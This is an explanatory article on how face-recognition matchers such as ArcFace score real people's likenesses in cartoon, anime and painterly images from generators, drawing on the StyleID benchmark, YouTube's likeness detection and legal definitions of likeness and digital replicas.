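# Recognizing real people in cartoons, caricatures, sketches and partly hidden faces made by image generators

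## How a face matcher works and how it is used to check images

A *face matcher* is software that turns a face image into a list of numbers and compares that list with those of other faces to estimate whether the faces belong to the same person. Phones use face matchers to unlock the screen, and border posts use them to check passports. Image generators, programs that make a picture from a written request or another picture, can put a real person into a scene that never took place, so some services now use face matchers to compare the faces in generated or uploaded images with photographs of known people. In an *output check*, a service tests a generated image for a real person's likeness, before or after showing it.

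Developers train most face matchers on photographs. Generators also produce cartoons, watercolours and pencil sketches, and a viewer may recognize a person in a cartoon that the matcher scores as a stranger. *StyleID* (Yun, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study from the South Korean university KAIST, measured this. The researchers showed volunteers a portrait photograph next to a stylized picture, told them the second picture was an artistic rendering, and asked whether both depicted the same person. They kept only the pairs that the volunteers had judged correctly, so a viewer had recognized the person in every same-person pair that remained. They ran several matchers on these pairs. In the hardest test, which used pictures from two stylization methods absent from the study's training data, the widely used matcher ArcFace accepted 37% of the same-person pairs at a setting that accepted 1% of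 the different-person pairs.

The volunteers compared the images side by side with the photograph, so the figure may not apply to someone who recognizes a celebrity in a cartoon from memory. Still, the software rejected well over half of the likenesses that people had noticed, because of how a matcher works.

### From picture to score

A detector, usually a separate neural network, scans the picture and returns a box around each face. If it finds no face, the process stops without a score, and whoever builds the check has to decide whether such a picture passes. This decision seldom matters much for photographs, but it is important for cartoons, because the detector may miss a face drawn as two dots and a line.

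Next, the software aligns the face. It locates a few landmarks, usually the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth, then rotates, scales and shifts the picture to bring them as close as possible to fixed positions. *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the matcher of that name, used five such points and cropped the images to 112 by 112 pixels. Alignment removes differences in framing, which have nothing to do with identity, but it relies on the face having roughly the expected proportions. Rotating, scaling and shifting don't change those proportions, so a drawn face with huge eyes and a tiny mouth enters the next stage with its features out of place.

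A second network turns the square into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the face from then on. ArcFace uses 512 numbers. The identity lies in the direction of the whole list, treated as a vector in 512-dimensional space, and no single number represents the nose or the brow. When Deng and colleagues had several pictures of one person, they averaged the embeddings. Their larger network took about 15 milliseconds per face on the hardware of the time, which is fast enough for a service to run it on every image it handles.

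The matcher then compares the new embedding *a* with the embedding *b* of a reference photograph by *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between the two arrows:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and the denominator divides out their lengths. A value of 1 means the lists point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at a right angle. The software treats two faces as the same person if their similarity is above a set *threshold*. Yun and colleagues give 0.3 to 0.5 as the commonly used range, which corresponds to angles between about 73 and 60 degrees.

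An invented example with three numbers per face instead of 512 shows the whole calculation. Anna's reference photograph has the embedding (2, 1, 2).

| Picture | Embedding | Length | Similarity with Anna's reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another photograph of Anna | (2, 2, 1) | 3 | 8/9 ≈ 0.89 |
| Cartoon of Anna | (−3, 2, 6) | 7 | 8/21 ≈ 0.38 |
| Photograph of a stranger | (3, −6, 2) | 7 | 4/21 ≈ 0.19 |

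For the cartoon, the products are −6, 2 and 12, which add up to 8. The lengths of the two arrows are 3 and 7, which multiply to 21, so the score is 8 ÷ 21, or about 0.38. At a threshold of 0.4, the software accepts the second photograph and rejects both the cartoon and the stranger. The cartoon's score is twice the stranger's because it resembles Anna, but the accept-or-reject result doesn't show that difference.

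A similarity of 0.4 between two photographs is a strong score. It would be weak evidence in three dimensions, but in a space of 512 dimensions, two directions picked at random are almost always close to a right angle, and their cosine typically differs from zero by only about 0.04. Real faces are not spread out quite as evenly as random directions, so this comparison is approximate.

### Training with an angular margin

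The network learns which way each embedding should point by being trained to classify photographs by person. Deng and colleagues' main training set held 5.8 million photographs of 85,000 people. During training, each person has an arrow that serves as a centre for their photographs. The network computes an embedding for a photograph and measures its angle to all 85,000 centres. The penalty (the *loss*) is large when the embedding lies far from its own person's centre compared with the others. Training adjusts the network and the centres to reduce the loss.

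Ordinary classification stops pushing once the right centre is clearly the nearest, which leaves the clusters loose. ArcFace adds a handicap: before it computes the loss, it widens the angle to the correct centre by a fixed amount, the *margin*. For a single photograph the loss is then

$$\text{loss}=\log\left(1+\sum_{k\neq p}\exp\left(s\cos\theta_k-s\cos(\theta_p+m)\right)\right)$$

Here *p* is the person in the photograph, *k* is each other person in the training set in turn, and θₖ is the angle between the photograph's embedding and person *k*'s centre. Deng and colleagues write the same quantity as the logarithm of a fraction, averaged over a batch of photographs. The margin *m* is 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees. The scale *s*, which Deng and colleagues set to 64, enlarges the differences between cosines.

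Suppose a photograph is 60 degrees from its own centre and 80 degrees from the only rival centre. Without the margin, the right person's term in the exponent is 64 × 0.5 = 32 and the rival's is 64 × 0.174 ≈ 11. The loss is then below a billionth, which leaves training nothing to improve. With the margin, the 60 degrees become nearly 89, the right person's term drops to about 1.5, and the loss rises to about 9.6. The loss becomes small again only when the photograph is much nearer its own centre or the rival centre is farther away. During ArcFace's training, the angle between a photograph and its own centre fell from about 90 degrees to about 30.

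After training, the developers discard the 85,000 centres and keep the network. It has learned to place photographs of the same face close together and photographs of different faces far apart, and it also does this for people outside the training set. On Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard collection of photographs for testing matchers, ArcFace classified 99.83% of pairs correctly.

Training averages the loss over photographs, so it only directly controls where the network places photographs. The network can use any cue that separates 85,000 people in photographs, such as the spacing of the eyes, the texture of skin or the way light falls across a cheekbone. A watercolour removes some of these cues and a caricature deliberately distorts others. Some cues may remain in a drawing, so the matcher won't necessarily fail. But a high score on photographs gives no reason to expect a stable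 one on drawings, so how much carries over has to be measured.

Deng and colleagues found that even in photographs, differences in pose and age widened the angles between pictures of the same person, which changed the best threshold. Accuracy fell from 99.8% on LFW to 95.5% on a version rebuilt to include large age gaps and 92.1% on one rebuilt to include large changes of pose. If turning the head shifts the scores that much, redrawing the face could easily shift them further.

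Yun and colleagues tested something close to this. They rendered heads from 14 viewpoints, once realistically and once stylized, and compared the views of each head with one another. ArcFace's average similarity was 0.83 for the realistic heads and 0.44 for the stylized ones. Stylized views were compared only with other stylized views, so the drop cannot come from comparing a drawing with a photograph. Some of it may come from the stylization altering the face slightly from view to view.

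### Counting the errors

A matcher can wrongly reject a same-person pair or wrongly accept a different-person pair, and a single accuracy figure combines the two errors. The *true positive rate* (TPR), which some papers call the true accept rate, is the share of same-person pairs that the matcher accepts. The *false positive rate* (FPR), or false accept rate, is the share of different-person pairs that it accepts. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates and never lowers either. A TPR therefore means little without the FPR at which it was measured, so researchers usually fix the FPR (Yun and colleagues chose 1%) and report the TPR at that level.

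*AUROC* is the probability that a random same-person pair scores higher than a random different-person pair, so it doesn't depend on a threshold. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Suppose three same-person pairs score 0.62, 0.45 and 0.35, and two different-person pairs score 0.40 and 0.10. The same-person pair scores higher in five of the six possible comparisons (0.35 is below 0.40), so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. The TPR and FPR do change with the threshold. At 0.5 the TPR is 1/3 and the FPR is 0, while at 0.3 the TPR is 1 and the FPR is 1/2.

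A matcher can therefore have a good AUROC and still give useless verdicts. In Yun and colleagues' hardest test, ArcFace had an AUROC of 0.87, but its accuracy at thresholds of 0.4 and 0.5 was exactly 50%. Half the pairs in the set showed the same person, so 50% is the result of labeling every pair as different people. At a threshold of 0.3, accuracy was barely better. The change of style had largely kept the order of the scores but lowered them below the range where people normally set a threshold.

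Lowering the threshold for drawings helps only to a limited extent. ArcFace achieved the 37% quoted earlier with a threshold adjusted for these pictures, at a false positive rate of 1%, which is far too high for most output checks.

### One reference photograph or a whole watchlist

The reason has to do with how many comparisons the check makes. Unlocking a phone takes one comparison, to confirm that the face is the owner's, which is called *verification*. An output check usually has no name to start from, so it has to compare the image with reference photographs of everyone on a *watchlist*, the set of people it searches for. Each person added to the list is another chance of a false match, so the overall chance of one grows quickly.

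In the invented example, suppose a second person, Ben, is on the watchlist with the embedding (−1, −2, 2). His similarity with Anna's reference is exactly 0, so the matcher would not confuse their photographs. But his similarity with the cartoon of Anna is 11/21, or 0.52. At a threshold of 0.4, verifying the cartoon against Anna's photograph fails to match her, while searching the watchlist wrongly returns Ben.

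Tests on photographs show that matching becomes much harder as the number of people grows. Using a smaller version of ArcFace, Deng and colleagues averaged the embeddings for each of the 5,749 people in LFW and found each person's nearest neighbour, which was on average 67 degrees away, a cosine of about 0.40. In a list of a few thousand names, the closest stranger is therefore typically around the usual threshold. Their full model got 99.83% right on LFW, but found only 79% of the true matches on a far larger benchmark with some 0.4 trillion comparisons and a permitted false positive rate of one in a billion.

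Published search results also need careful reading. In MegaFace, a test where the system must find the right person among a million other images, ArcFace ranked the right person first in only 81% of searches, against a TPR of 97% in verification. Deng and colleagues then went through the data by hand and found many wrong labels. After they corrected these, both figures were about 98%. MegaFace also always includes the right person among the images, whereas most pictures that pass through an output check show nobody on the watchlist, so the correct result is no match.

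### YouTube's likeness detection

YouTube's likeness detection is a large public system that relies on the face alone. It checks uploaded videos, which may come from any generator, for people who have asked to be on its watchlist. Some other systems use more than the face, such as OpenAI's output monitor, which checks the whole picture.

According to YouTube's Help page, a person enrols by submitting a government-issued identity document and a short selfie video. YouTube builds a template from the selfie video and from images of the face in the person's own uploads. *Likeness detection* (Rijo, 2026) describes the template as a mathematical representation of the face rather than a stored photograph, which makes it an embedding or something close to one. YouTube does not name the model on its Help page.

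The system searches each new upload once and does not search older videos. To find enrolled people, it has to detect every face in a video, including children's faces, and YouTube says it immediately discards the data for faces that match nobody enrolled. Matches go into a queue, where the enrolled person, or someone else with the right access to the channel, looks at each video and decides whether to request its removal on privacy grounds, file a copyright request or archive it, which leaves it online. YouTube's reviewers then assess any privacy request, and may see a frame from the selfie video to help them identify the person.

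When people are involved at both ends of the process, a false match does little more than take up somebody's time. YouTube warns that the queue may contain genuine footage of the enrolled person, such as clips that other channels have copied. False matches became potentially more serious in August 2026, when, according to Rijo, matches could also become "likeness claims", which can block a video completely. *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos* (Rijo, 2026) lists the grounds on which an uploader can object. One is that the person named in the claim does not appear in the video, which Rijo considers the category most likely to arise from a false positive in the matching. The announcement gave no figure for how many disputes succeed, so it cannot be used to estimate the false positive rate.

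Misses are harder to count, because someone with an empty queue cannot tell whether no fakes exist or the system failed to find them. YouTube acknowledges on the Help page that the feature can overlook altered or generated videos, adding that "we're still tuning the software", and directs people who find such a video to the ordinary privacy complaint. Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists* quotes a YouTube executive, Amjad Hanif, who called most of what the tool finds "fairly benign"; creators had asked for relatively few removals. His description may well be accurate for the videos that the matcher caught, but it does not cover those it missed.

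YouTube has quickly widened access to its likeness detection tool. It began developing the tool in 2024 with the Creative Artists Agency, a talent agency, and opened it in October 2025 to members of its Partner Program, who earn money from their videos. YouTube's *Expanding likeness detection to civic leaders and journalists* announced a pilot for officials, political candidates and reporters in March 2026. In April, its *Expanding likeness detection to the entertainment industry* (2026) extended access to celebrities and their agencies, whether or not the celebrity has a channel. The largest expansion came in May, when Android Authority's *YouTube will now help you catch AI clones of yourself* (2026) reported that the tool would open to all eligible users aged 18 or over within weeks, and that YouTube would count virtually any of them as a creator. YouTube still calls the feature experimental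 and does not offer it in every country. TikTok was testing a similar tool by July, according to Priyadarshini's *After YouTube, TikTok is testing its own AI likeness detection tool* (2026).

YouTube's latest additions concern sound. In *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections*, Macdonald (2026) describes voice matching as an extra layer meant to make the matches more accurate. In *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music*, Diab (2026) announced in December that YouTube had started to roll out detection of simulated singing voices for artists. Neither helps identify a person in a silent cartoon. YouTube does not appear to have published an accuracy figure for drawn or animated faces, and its Help page does not mention them.

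A cartoon might stay up even if a face matcher correctly identifies the person in it. Under YouTube's privacy guidelines, a video qualifies for removal as AI-generated or synthetic content if it shows a "realistic" altered or synthetic version of the person that other people could recognize.

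## Deciding when a drawing counts as a depiction of a real person

To count a check's errors, a tester first has to record which real person, if any, each test picture depicts. This is obvious for a passport photograph, because a particular person sat for it, but no one sits for a generated cartoon. The tester can take the answer from the request (the person the user named or supplied a photograph of), from viewers (the person they recognize) or from the law (the person, if any, who has a legal right against the picture).

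A drawing can count as a depiction of someone because the request named them or because viewers recognize them. These criteria usually agree for a good photorealistic picture of a film star, but they can disagree when the generator fails to produce a likeness. *NAMESAKES* (Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) asked four image generators for pictures of 1,269 public figures by name and used ArcFace, a face-recognition model, to compare the results with a real photograph of each person. For the actress Casey Wilson, two generators from the Stable Diffusion XL family produced faces with an average similarity above 0.37, while two from the Flux family stayed below 0.07 and drew a generic woman. A check that lets the Flux pictures through has missed four depictions of Wilson per generator if the request decides who is depicted, but has probably missed nothing if viewers decide. Requests can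 also be ambiguous, since "Michael Jordan" is the name of both a basketball player and a well-known machine learning researcher.

A generated face can also resemble a real person whom the user never had in mind. A user might ask for a silver-haired man in a dinner jacket and get a face that people take for George Clooney. Bariach, Hogan and McBride (2024), in *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation*, describe a similar case with a human actor. An Israeli coffee company made a commercial using an actor who resembled Clooney, the face of its competitor Nespresso. Israel's Supreme Court held that a reasonable viewer would see no likeness, because the company meant to ridicule Nespresso rather than imitate Clooney. The joke presumably worked only if viewers thought of Clooney, so the court's finding on likeness did not match what viewers recognized. The singer Ariana Grande sued the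 clothing company Forever 21 over a model who looked "strikingly similar" to her. If someone gave that model's photograph to a generator, the source label would name the model, but the legal claim might be Grande's.

The table uses the definition in the NO FAKES bill, a proposal before the US Congress that covers only highly realistic pictures.

| Picture | Person requested | Person viewers recognize | Person covered by the bill's definition |
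|---|---|---|---|
| Flux portrait requested as Casey Wilson | Casey Wilson | Probably nobody | Nobody |
| Cartoon of a film star that fans recognize | The star | The star | Probably nobody |
| Photorealistic invented face that happens to resemble a film star | Nobody | The star | Possibly the star |

Researchers like to take the answer from the request, since the generator's input is already on file. But most of the harm a likeness can do comes through the people who see it, which is a good reason to ask viewers whom they recognize. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Governing the likeness* uses recognition as its test, under which an image contains a person's likeness if it is possible to recognize that specific individual in it. The project's page shows a Pixar-style picture of its leader, Bernie Hogan, which he made with a generator he had trained on his own face. Bariach, Hogan and McBride's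 own definition is narrower. It requires that the picture identify the person and also be likely to leave viewers uncertain whether it represents that person. This definition fits drawings less well, because an unmistakable cartoon leaves no such uncertainty.

### Asking people to compare pictures

Yun and colleagues started from the source label and then had viewers confirm it. They took portraits from FFHQ, a public collection of faces from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and left out pictures with strongly turned heads or more than one person. Three generators (IP-Adapter, InstantID and InfiniteYou) redrew the faces in ten styles, including watercolour, cyberpunk and anime. Each generator has a *stylization strength* setting that controls how far the result departs from the photograph. The researchers divided this setting into seven steps, which gave 210 combinations of generator, style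 and strength.

Seventy participants each answered 91 questions about whether a photograph and a stylized picture showed the same person. The researchers discarded answers given before the images had loaded or after more than 100 seconds. They also asked the last question twice in a row to catch guessing, and excluded the two participants who changed their answer, leaving 68.

Checking whether people give the same answer twice is a fairly weak test. Someone guessing at random would pass half the time, so if the two people who failed were guessing, about two other guessers probably passed. Someone who clicked "yes" throughout would also have passed. A handful of careless people among 68 wouldn't change the results much, but Yun and colleagues relied on a separate group of only 28 for the study's hardest test set and one other.

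Another weakness of same-or-different questions is that two viewers can see the same resemblance but answer differently, because one says "same" at the first hint of it and the other wants to be sure. A *forced choice* avoids this. In their second study, Yun and colleagues showed participants a photograph and two stylized pictures, one of the same person and one of somebody else, and asked them to pick the match. Being quick to say "same" gives a viewer no advantage here, since exactly one picture is right. The researchers recruited 76 people, of whom 72 passed the consistency check, and collected 4,315 valid answers. They used new photographs from FFHQ, again with ten styles and seven strengths.

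### Recognition curves

Yun and colleagues used the forced-choice results to plot the share of correct answers against stylization strength for each combination of style and generator. These recognition curves generally fall as stylization increases. If the pictures kept no likeness of the person and offered no other clue, a curve would level off at 50%, because half of all guesses would be right.

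IP-Adapter's curves dropped sharply as stylization strength rose, while those of InstantID and InfiniteYou declined more gradually. Yun and colleagues conclude that the latter two are inherently better at retaining identity. They may be right, but stylization strength is a poor basis for comparing generators because the setting controls different things in each. In IP-Adapter, it changes the weight of the written request and of the layers that feed the source face into the picture. In InstantID, it changes the strength of the style request and of an additional network that steers the image. The researchers point out that the same setting need not produce the same visible change in two generators. A generator that stylizes only mildly at its maximum setting would have a flat curve even if it preserved faces no better than the others at an equal amount of visible stylization.

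The curves also differed between styles from a single generator. The study didn't test why, but a likely reason is that styles discard different parts of a face. A watercolour can wash out the skin and keep the spacing of the features, whereas anime usually enlarges the eyes and shrinks the nose and mouth. A strength that leaves a face recognizable in one style could easily make it unrecognizable in the other. Anyone building a test set therefore can't pick a single strength and assume people will still recognize the faces in every style.

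Individual points on the curves are also imprecise. If the 4,315 answers were spread evenly over the 210 combinations, each combination received about 20, so one different answer would change its result by about five percentage points. A true rate of 90% could easily be measured as 80% or 100%. Fitting a curve through all seven strengths smooths out some of this noise because each curve uses about 140 answers.

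Yun and colleagues needed the curves to choose pictures for training their own matcher, so they had to decide how much recognition was enough. They compared examples from settings where 70% of answers were correct with examples from settings where more than 90% were correct. The faces still looked like the same people above 90% but had noticeably changed at 70%.

Why is 70% so lax, when it sounds like a clear majority? Suppose viewers truly recognize the person in a share *k* of the trials and guess in the rest, getting half of those right. The share of correct answers *p* is then

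$$p = k + \frac{1-k}{2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k = 2p - 1$$

With 70% correct, viewers recognized the person in only 40% of the trials. With 90% correct, they did so in 80%.

The 70% standard may be even weaker than this suggests. Yun and colleagues note that viewers can often choose correctly from coarse cues such as gender. If a style destroyed every individual feature but left gender clear, and the wrong option were a randomly chosen person, the two options would differ in gender in about half the trials. Viewers would get all of those right and, by guessing, half of the others, scoring 75% without recognizing anybody. Cues such as age and hair colour would raise the score further. A 90% standard is much harder to reach this way, though not impossible, and the researchers based it on inspecting examples rather than on a further measurement. As a safeguard, they also kept only the two best-recognized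 strengths for each generator and style. A more direct remedy would be to match the wrong option to the right one in gender, age and hair, so that viewers would have to recognize the individual face.

### The pictures people disagreed about

The same-or-different study produced 6,088 valid answers, but the main benchmark contains 3,551. Yun and colleagues removed the answers that contradicted the source label, then dropped more to balance the same-person and different-person pairs. The 2,537 removed answers include both groups, so their total doesn't measure how often people were wrong.

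This filter is reasonable because it would be unfair to penalize a matcher for rejecting a picture when a viewer can also see that the generator failed to capture the person's likeness. But it also removes the ambiguous cases that an output check will meet in use. These include accidental lookalikes, where a stylized picture of one person convinced a viewer that it showed another. The benchmark doesn't penalize a matcher that would accept such pairs, so that matcher's false positive rate may well be higher in real use. The benchmark also can't be used to compare matchers with people, because the filter guarantees that the people score 100%.

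The same matcher can get different scores depending on whether the tester uses source labels or viewers' judgments to decide which cartoons count as depictions. In an invented example, a generator makes 100 cartoons from 100 photographs, and viewers recognize the person in 70 of them. A matcher accepts 49 of those 70 and 3 of the other 30. Scored against the source labels, which count all 100 cartoons as depictions, its true positive rate is 52%. Scored only on the 70 cartoons that viewers recognized, its true positive rate is 70%. If the tester keeps the other 30 but counts them as non-depictions, the 3 acceptances that were correct under the source labels become false positives, at a rate of 10%.

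When several viewers judge each cartoon, a tester can record the share who recognized the person instead of labeling the cartoon "depicts" or "does not depict". The matcher's results can then be reported separately for cartoons in which nearly everyone recognized the person, those that split the viewers, and those in which hardly anyone did. A miss is a serious failure if nearly everyone recognized the person, but it may be the right result if hardly anyone did.

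### Viewers who know the face

The people in FFHQ are strangers to almost everyone, so Yun and colleagues' participants had no memory of the faces to help them. A film fan may have watched an actor's face for hours, and recognizing it in a cartoon is a different ability from matching two pictures of a stranger. In *Variability in photos of the same face* (2011), Rob Jenkins and colleagues asked people to sort 40 shuffled photographs of two Dutch celebrities, 20 of each, by person. British participants who didn't know the celebrities usually made far more than two piles, because they took different photographs of one woman for different women. Dutch participants, who knew the celebrities, nearly always made two piles.

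Those were ordinary photographs, so the result may not carry over unchanged to cartoons. Familiarity probably still matters when the face is drawn, though. A fan may recognize an actor in a cartoon that someone who doesn't know the actor's face would reject, and may also reject a bland, roughly similar face that the other person would accept.

Alper and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to judge generated pictures of 100 celebrities, chosen to balance demographic groups and cover a range of fame. Workers first saw a celebrity's name with a real photograph and said whether they recognized the person. They then rated the generated picture against the photograph on a scale from 1 (different person) to 5 (same person). Each batch of 25 names also contained a hidden control, two real photographs of the same person, and the researchers rejected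 any batch in which the worker rated that pair below 4. This removed 2 of 38 batches and left nine ratings per celebrity.

Alper and colleagues could have used the recognition question to compare fans with strangers, but they published the ratings of both together. Their pictures came from plain requests for "a picture of the person", without any drawn style, and raters saw the photograph beside the generated picture. To test recognition of cartoons, it would be better to show viewers the cartoon first, with no name or photograph, and ask them who it is. They would then see the photograph and give a rating. This would measure both recognition from memory and side-by-side comparison on the same pictures.

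Celebrities' average ratings correlated only moderately with ArcFace's similarity scores, at 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was 0.74 for white celebrities and 0.36 for Asian ones, and 0.65 for men and 0.47 for women. Alper and colleagues attribute the differences to the known biases of face matchers. This is plausible, but some of the error could come from the raters, since people tend to be worse at telling apart faces from ethnic groups they rarely see, and the researchers did not analyse who the raters were. The groups were also small, with 25 celebrities in each of the four ethnic groups if they were equal in size. Yun and colleagues' benchmark can't resolve this because, by their own account, it is skewed towards young, white faces.

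Which viewers to ask depends on whom the watchlist is meant to protect. For film stars, a sample of people who know their work is enough. But when classmates pass around a cartoon of a teenager, only people who know her can recognize her, so the correct labels would have to come from them. YouTube partly solves this problem by having the enrolled person review the matches.

### When the law asks for realism

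Bariach and colleagues trace court cases over unauthorized drawings back to 1858, when a French court ordered the seizure of illustrations that showed a famous actress on her deathbed. They conclude from later cases that likeness depends on a consensus of viewers, not on any objective trait. Some French legal scholars of the last century opposed any right to one's likeness because it was so hard to prove that a picture showed a specific person.

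In *Ali v. Playgirl* (1978), a federal court in New York held that a drawing of Muhammad Ali qualified as his "portrait or picture", which state law protected against commercial use without consent. *Playgirl* magazine had printed an illustration of a nude Black man sitting in the corner of a boxing ring, in a style between a realistic portrait and a cartoon. The caption called him "Mystery Man", and the magazine did not name Ali. The court found Ali recognizable anyway from his cheekbones, nose, eyes, smile and hair. It added that the accompanying verse referred to the man as "the Greatest", as Ali called himself. The ruling was a preliminary injunction, an order made before a full trial.

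A face matcher could have used the cheekbones as evidence, but not the boxing ring or the verse. In *Brophy v. Almanzar*, which Bariach and colleagues also discuss, Kevin Brophy sued the rapper Cardi B because the cover of one of her releases put his back tattoo on a model whose face was hidden. The court let a jury decide whether he was "sufficiently identifiable", and in 2022 the jury found for Cardi B.

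Two recent legal texts written with AI in mind require more than a recognizable likeness. One is the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, which defines a deep fake as AI-generated or manipulated image, audio or video content that resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events and "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". A watercolour of the French president on a surfboard would not normally meet this definition, even if everyone recognizes him. But viewers take a courtroom sketch as a true record of a hearing, so a generated sketch of a politician in the dock might "falsely appear" truthful. The definition determines which content must be disclosed as artificial, but it does not give the person depicted a right to forbid the picture.

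The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) would give everyone such a right, famous or not, but only against a "digital replica". It defines this as a new, computer-generated and "highly realistic" representation that is "readily identifiable" as a person's voice or visual likeness. A cartoon that all of an actor's fans recognize is readily identifiable but would normally not be highly realistic. The bill's list of definitions does not explain "highly realistic", so it is unclear whether a court would apply the term to an animated figure with lifelike skin and hair. The definition of a digital replica does not require intent, so an accidental lookalike might qualify. Whoever publishes the picture would be liable only if they knew, or deliberately avoided knowing, that it was an unauthorized replica. A similarity score cannot show whether a picture is satire, which the bill exempts along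 with news, parody and some other uses unless the replica depicts sexually explicit conduct.

The bill is not law. Members of both chambers introduced it on 20 May 2026, according to Mondaq's *Trademark Law Alert* (2026). Mondaq's *Senate Committee Advances Bill To Protect Name, Image, Likeness And Voice* (2026) reports that the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it in June by a unanimous voice vote and sent it to the full Senate. The committee replaced the original text with a revised version but kept the definition of a digital replica. Congress had still not passed the bill when Bryan Lourd, head of the Creative Artists Agency, called on it to do so in an essay described in UA.News' *CAA CEO urges Congress to pass anti-deepfake law*.

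For now, a person in the United States depends on state law. Byte Back (2026) counts eight states with statutes on AI-generated replicas. Some of these statutes mainly cover performers, celebrities or the dead, while others protect any identifiable individual. There are also older rules, like the one Ali used. As introduced, the federal bill would override state claims only where they concern a digital replica as the bill defines it. That definition excludes drawings that aren't highly realistic, so a claim like Ali's would apparently survive.

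Under the bill as introduced, online services would also have no general duty to search for replicas. After a valid notice, some platforms would have to remove further copies of the same picture, using a "digital fingerprint" that identifies a particular piece of material rather than a face. A service that runs an output check is therefore largely free to decide what the check should catch. It can let most cartoons pass if it wants to flag only pictures that the bill would cover, but not if it wants to keep recognizable people out of its images. A test set can serve both purposes if viewers report whom they recognize in each picture and, separately, whether they would take it for a photograph.

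## Cartoon, anime and painterly images from generators

Viewers had recognized the person in every same-person pair in Yun and colleagues' benchmark, so any such pair that a matcher misses shows a likeness that people could see. The benchmark has three parts, each named for what was new to StyleID, the researchers' own matcher, which they trained on stylized faces. The part for unseen people uses styles and generators from StyleID's training data, but none of the same people. The part for unseen styles has eight styles that were not in the training data, all drawn by IP-Adapter. In the part for unseen generators, the people, styles and programs were all new. One of its two programs is MTG, a 2021 program that adapts a face generator to a style from a single example picture. The other is Flux.2, a general image generator and editor that Black Forest Labs released in 2025.

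These names mean little for ArcFace and AdaFace because both were trained on the same collection of photographs, so every cartoon in the benchmark was new to them. Any difference in their results between the parts therefore comes from the pictures. AdaFace is a later method related to ArcFace that adjusts the margin during training to the estimated quality of each photograph.

| Part of the benchmark | Matcher | TPR at 1% FPR | Accuracy at 0.3 | Accuracy at 0.4 | Accuracy at 0.5 | AUROC |
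|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen people | ArcFace | 0.765 | 0.793 | 0.727 | 0.645 | 0.942 |
| Unseen people | AdaFace | 0.784 | 0.818 | 0.772 | 0.685 | 0.950 |
| Unseen styles | ArcFace | 0.851 | 0.851 | 0.774 | 0.673 | 0.969 |
| Unseen styles | AdaFace | 0.856 | 0.867 | 0.819 | 0.710 | 0.976 |
| Unseen generators | ArcFace | 0.372 | 0.503 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.870 |
| Unseen generators | AdaFace | 0.317 | 0.512 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.871 |

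AdaFace's adjustment helps with poor photographs, but it does not consistently help with cartoons. Compared with ArcFace, AdaFace's TPR is about two percentage points higher on unseen people and more than five points lower on unseen generators.

Both matchers did better on the unseen styles than on the unseen people, which seems odd. The filtering may be responsible. IP-Adapter loses a likeness quickly as the stylization gets stronger, so viewers probably rejected many of its most stylized pictures, leaving mostly mild ones. The part for unseen people also mixes strengths, from pictures close to the photograph to extreme ones, so its 76.5% is an average over easy and hard cartoons. A service whose users mostly ask for heavily stylized anime would likely see a lower rate.

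Chance may also have contributed, because the two harder parts are small. The unseen styles may have 188 pairs of each kind and the unseen generators 489, since nearly all the published rates would then correspond to whole numbers of pairs. With 188 different-person pairs, a 1% FPR allows only one false match, so one or two pairs of unusually similar strangers determine the threshold for the whole part.

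### Lost ranking and misplaced thresholds

The accuracy columns also show how many likenesses each matcher accepted at the usual thresholds. When a test set has equal numbers of same-person and different-person pairs, accuracy is the average of the share of same-person pairs accepted and the share of different-person pairs rejected:

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{\text{TPR}+1-\text{FPR}}{2},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \text{TPR}=2\times\text{accuracy}-1+\text{FPR}$$

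Yun and colleagues report using equal numbers of same-person and different-person pairs, and their results support this. ArcFace's accuracy on unseen generators is 0.5000, the score a matcher would get by rejecting every pair in such a set. SigLIP2, a general image model in the same comparison, gives almost any two faces a similarity above 0.3, so at that threshold it accepts nearly every pair. Its accuracy is therefore close to the share of same-person pairs, at 0.4996 for unseen people and 0.5000 for each of the other parts.

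On unseen people, ArcFace's accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 is 0.645. If half the pairs were same-person pairs and ArcFace accepted none of the different-person pairs, its TPR (the share of same-person pairs it accepted) was 2 × 0.645 − 1, or 0.29. The same calculation gives a TPR of about 0.45 at a threshold of 0.4 and 0.58 at 0.3.

The assumption of no false matches is reasonable even at 0.3. If ArcFace had accepted 1% or more of the different-person pairs at that threshold, its TPR would have been at least 0.765, its value at a 1% FPR. By the formula, its FPR would then have been about 18%. Raising the FPR from 1% to 18% would therefore have produced no more correct matches, which is implausible for a matcher with an AUROC of 0.94. The threshold that gives a 1% FPR must therefore be below 0.3, outside the range that people normally use.

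A matcher can thus miss a cartoon for two reasons. The cartoon may score higher than nearly all the strangers but still fall below the usual threshold, which is then too high. Or too many strangers may score as high as the cartoon, so that no threshold can match it to the right person without extra false matches. The next table divides the same-person pairs accordingly, using 0.4 as the usual threshold and a 1% FPR as the limit on false matches.

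| Part of the benchmark | Matcher | Accepted at 0.4 | Gained by lowering the threshold | Still missed at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen people | ArcFace | 45% | 31% | 24% |
| Unseen people | AdaFace | 54% | 24% | 22% |
| Unseen styles | ArcFace | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| Unseen styles | AdaFace | 64% | 22% | 14% |
| Unseen generators | ArcFace | 0% | 37% | 63% |
| Unseen generators | AdaFace | 0% | 32% | 68% |

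For unseen people and styles, a misplaced threshold causes more of the misses than poorer ranking does. A developer could recover the likenesses missed because of the threshold without changing the matcher, though the new threshold would need to be chosen and tested carefully. On unseen generators, the usual threshold rejects everything, and correcting it still leaves nearly two thirds of the likenesses undetected.

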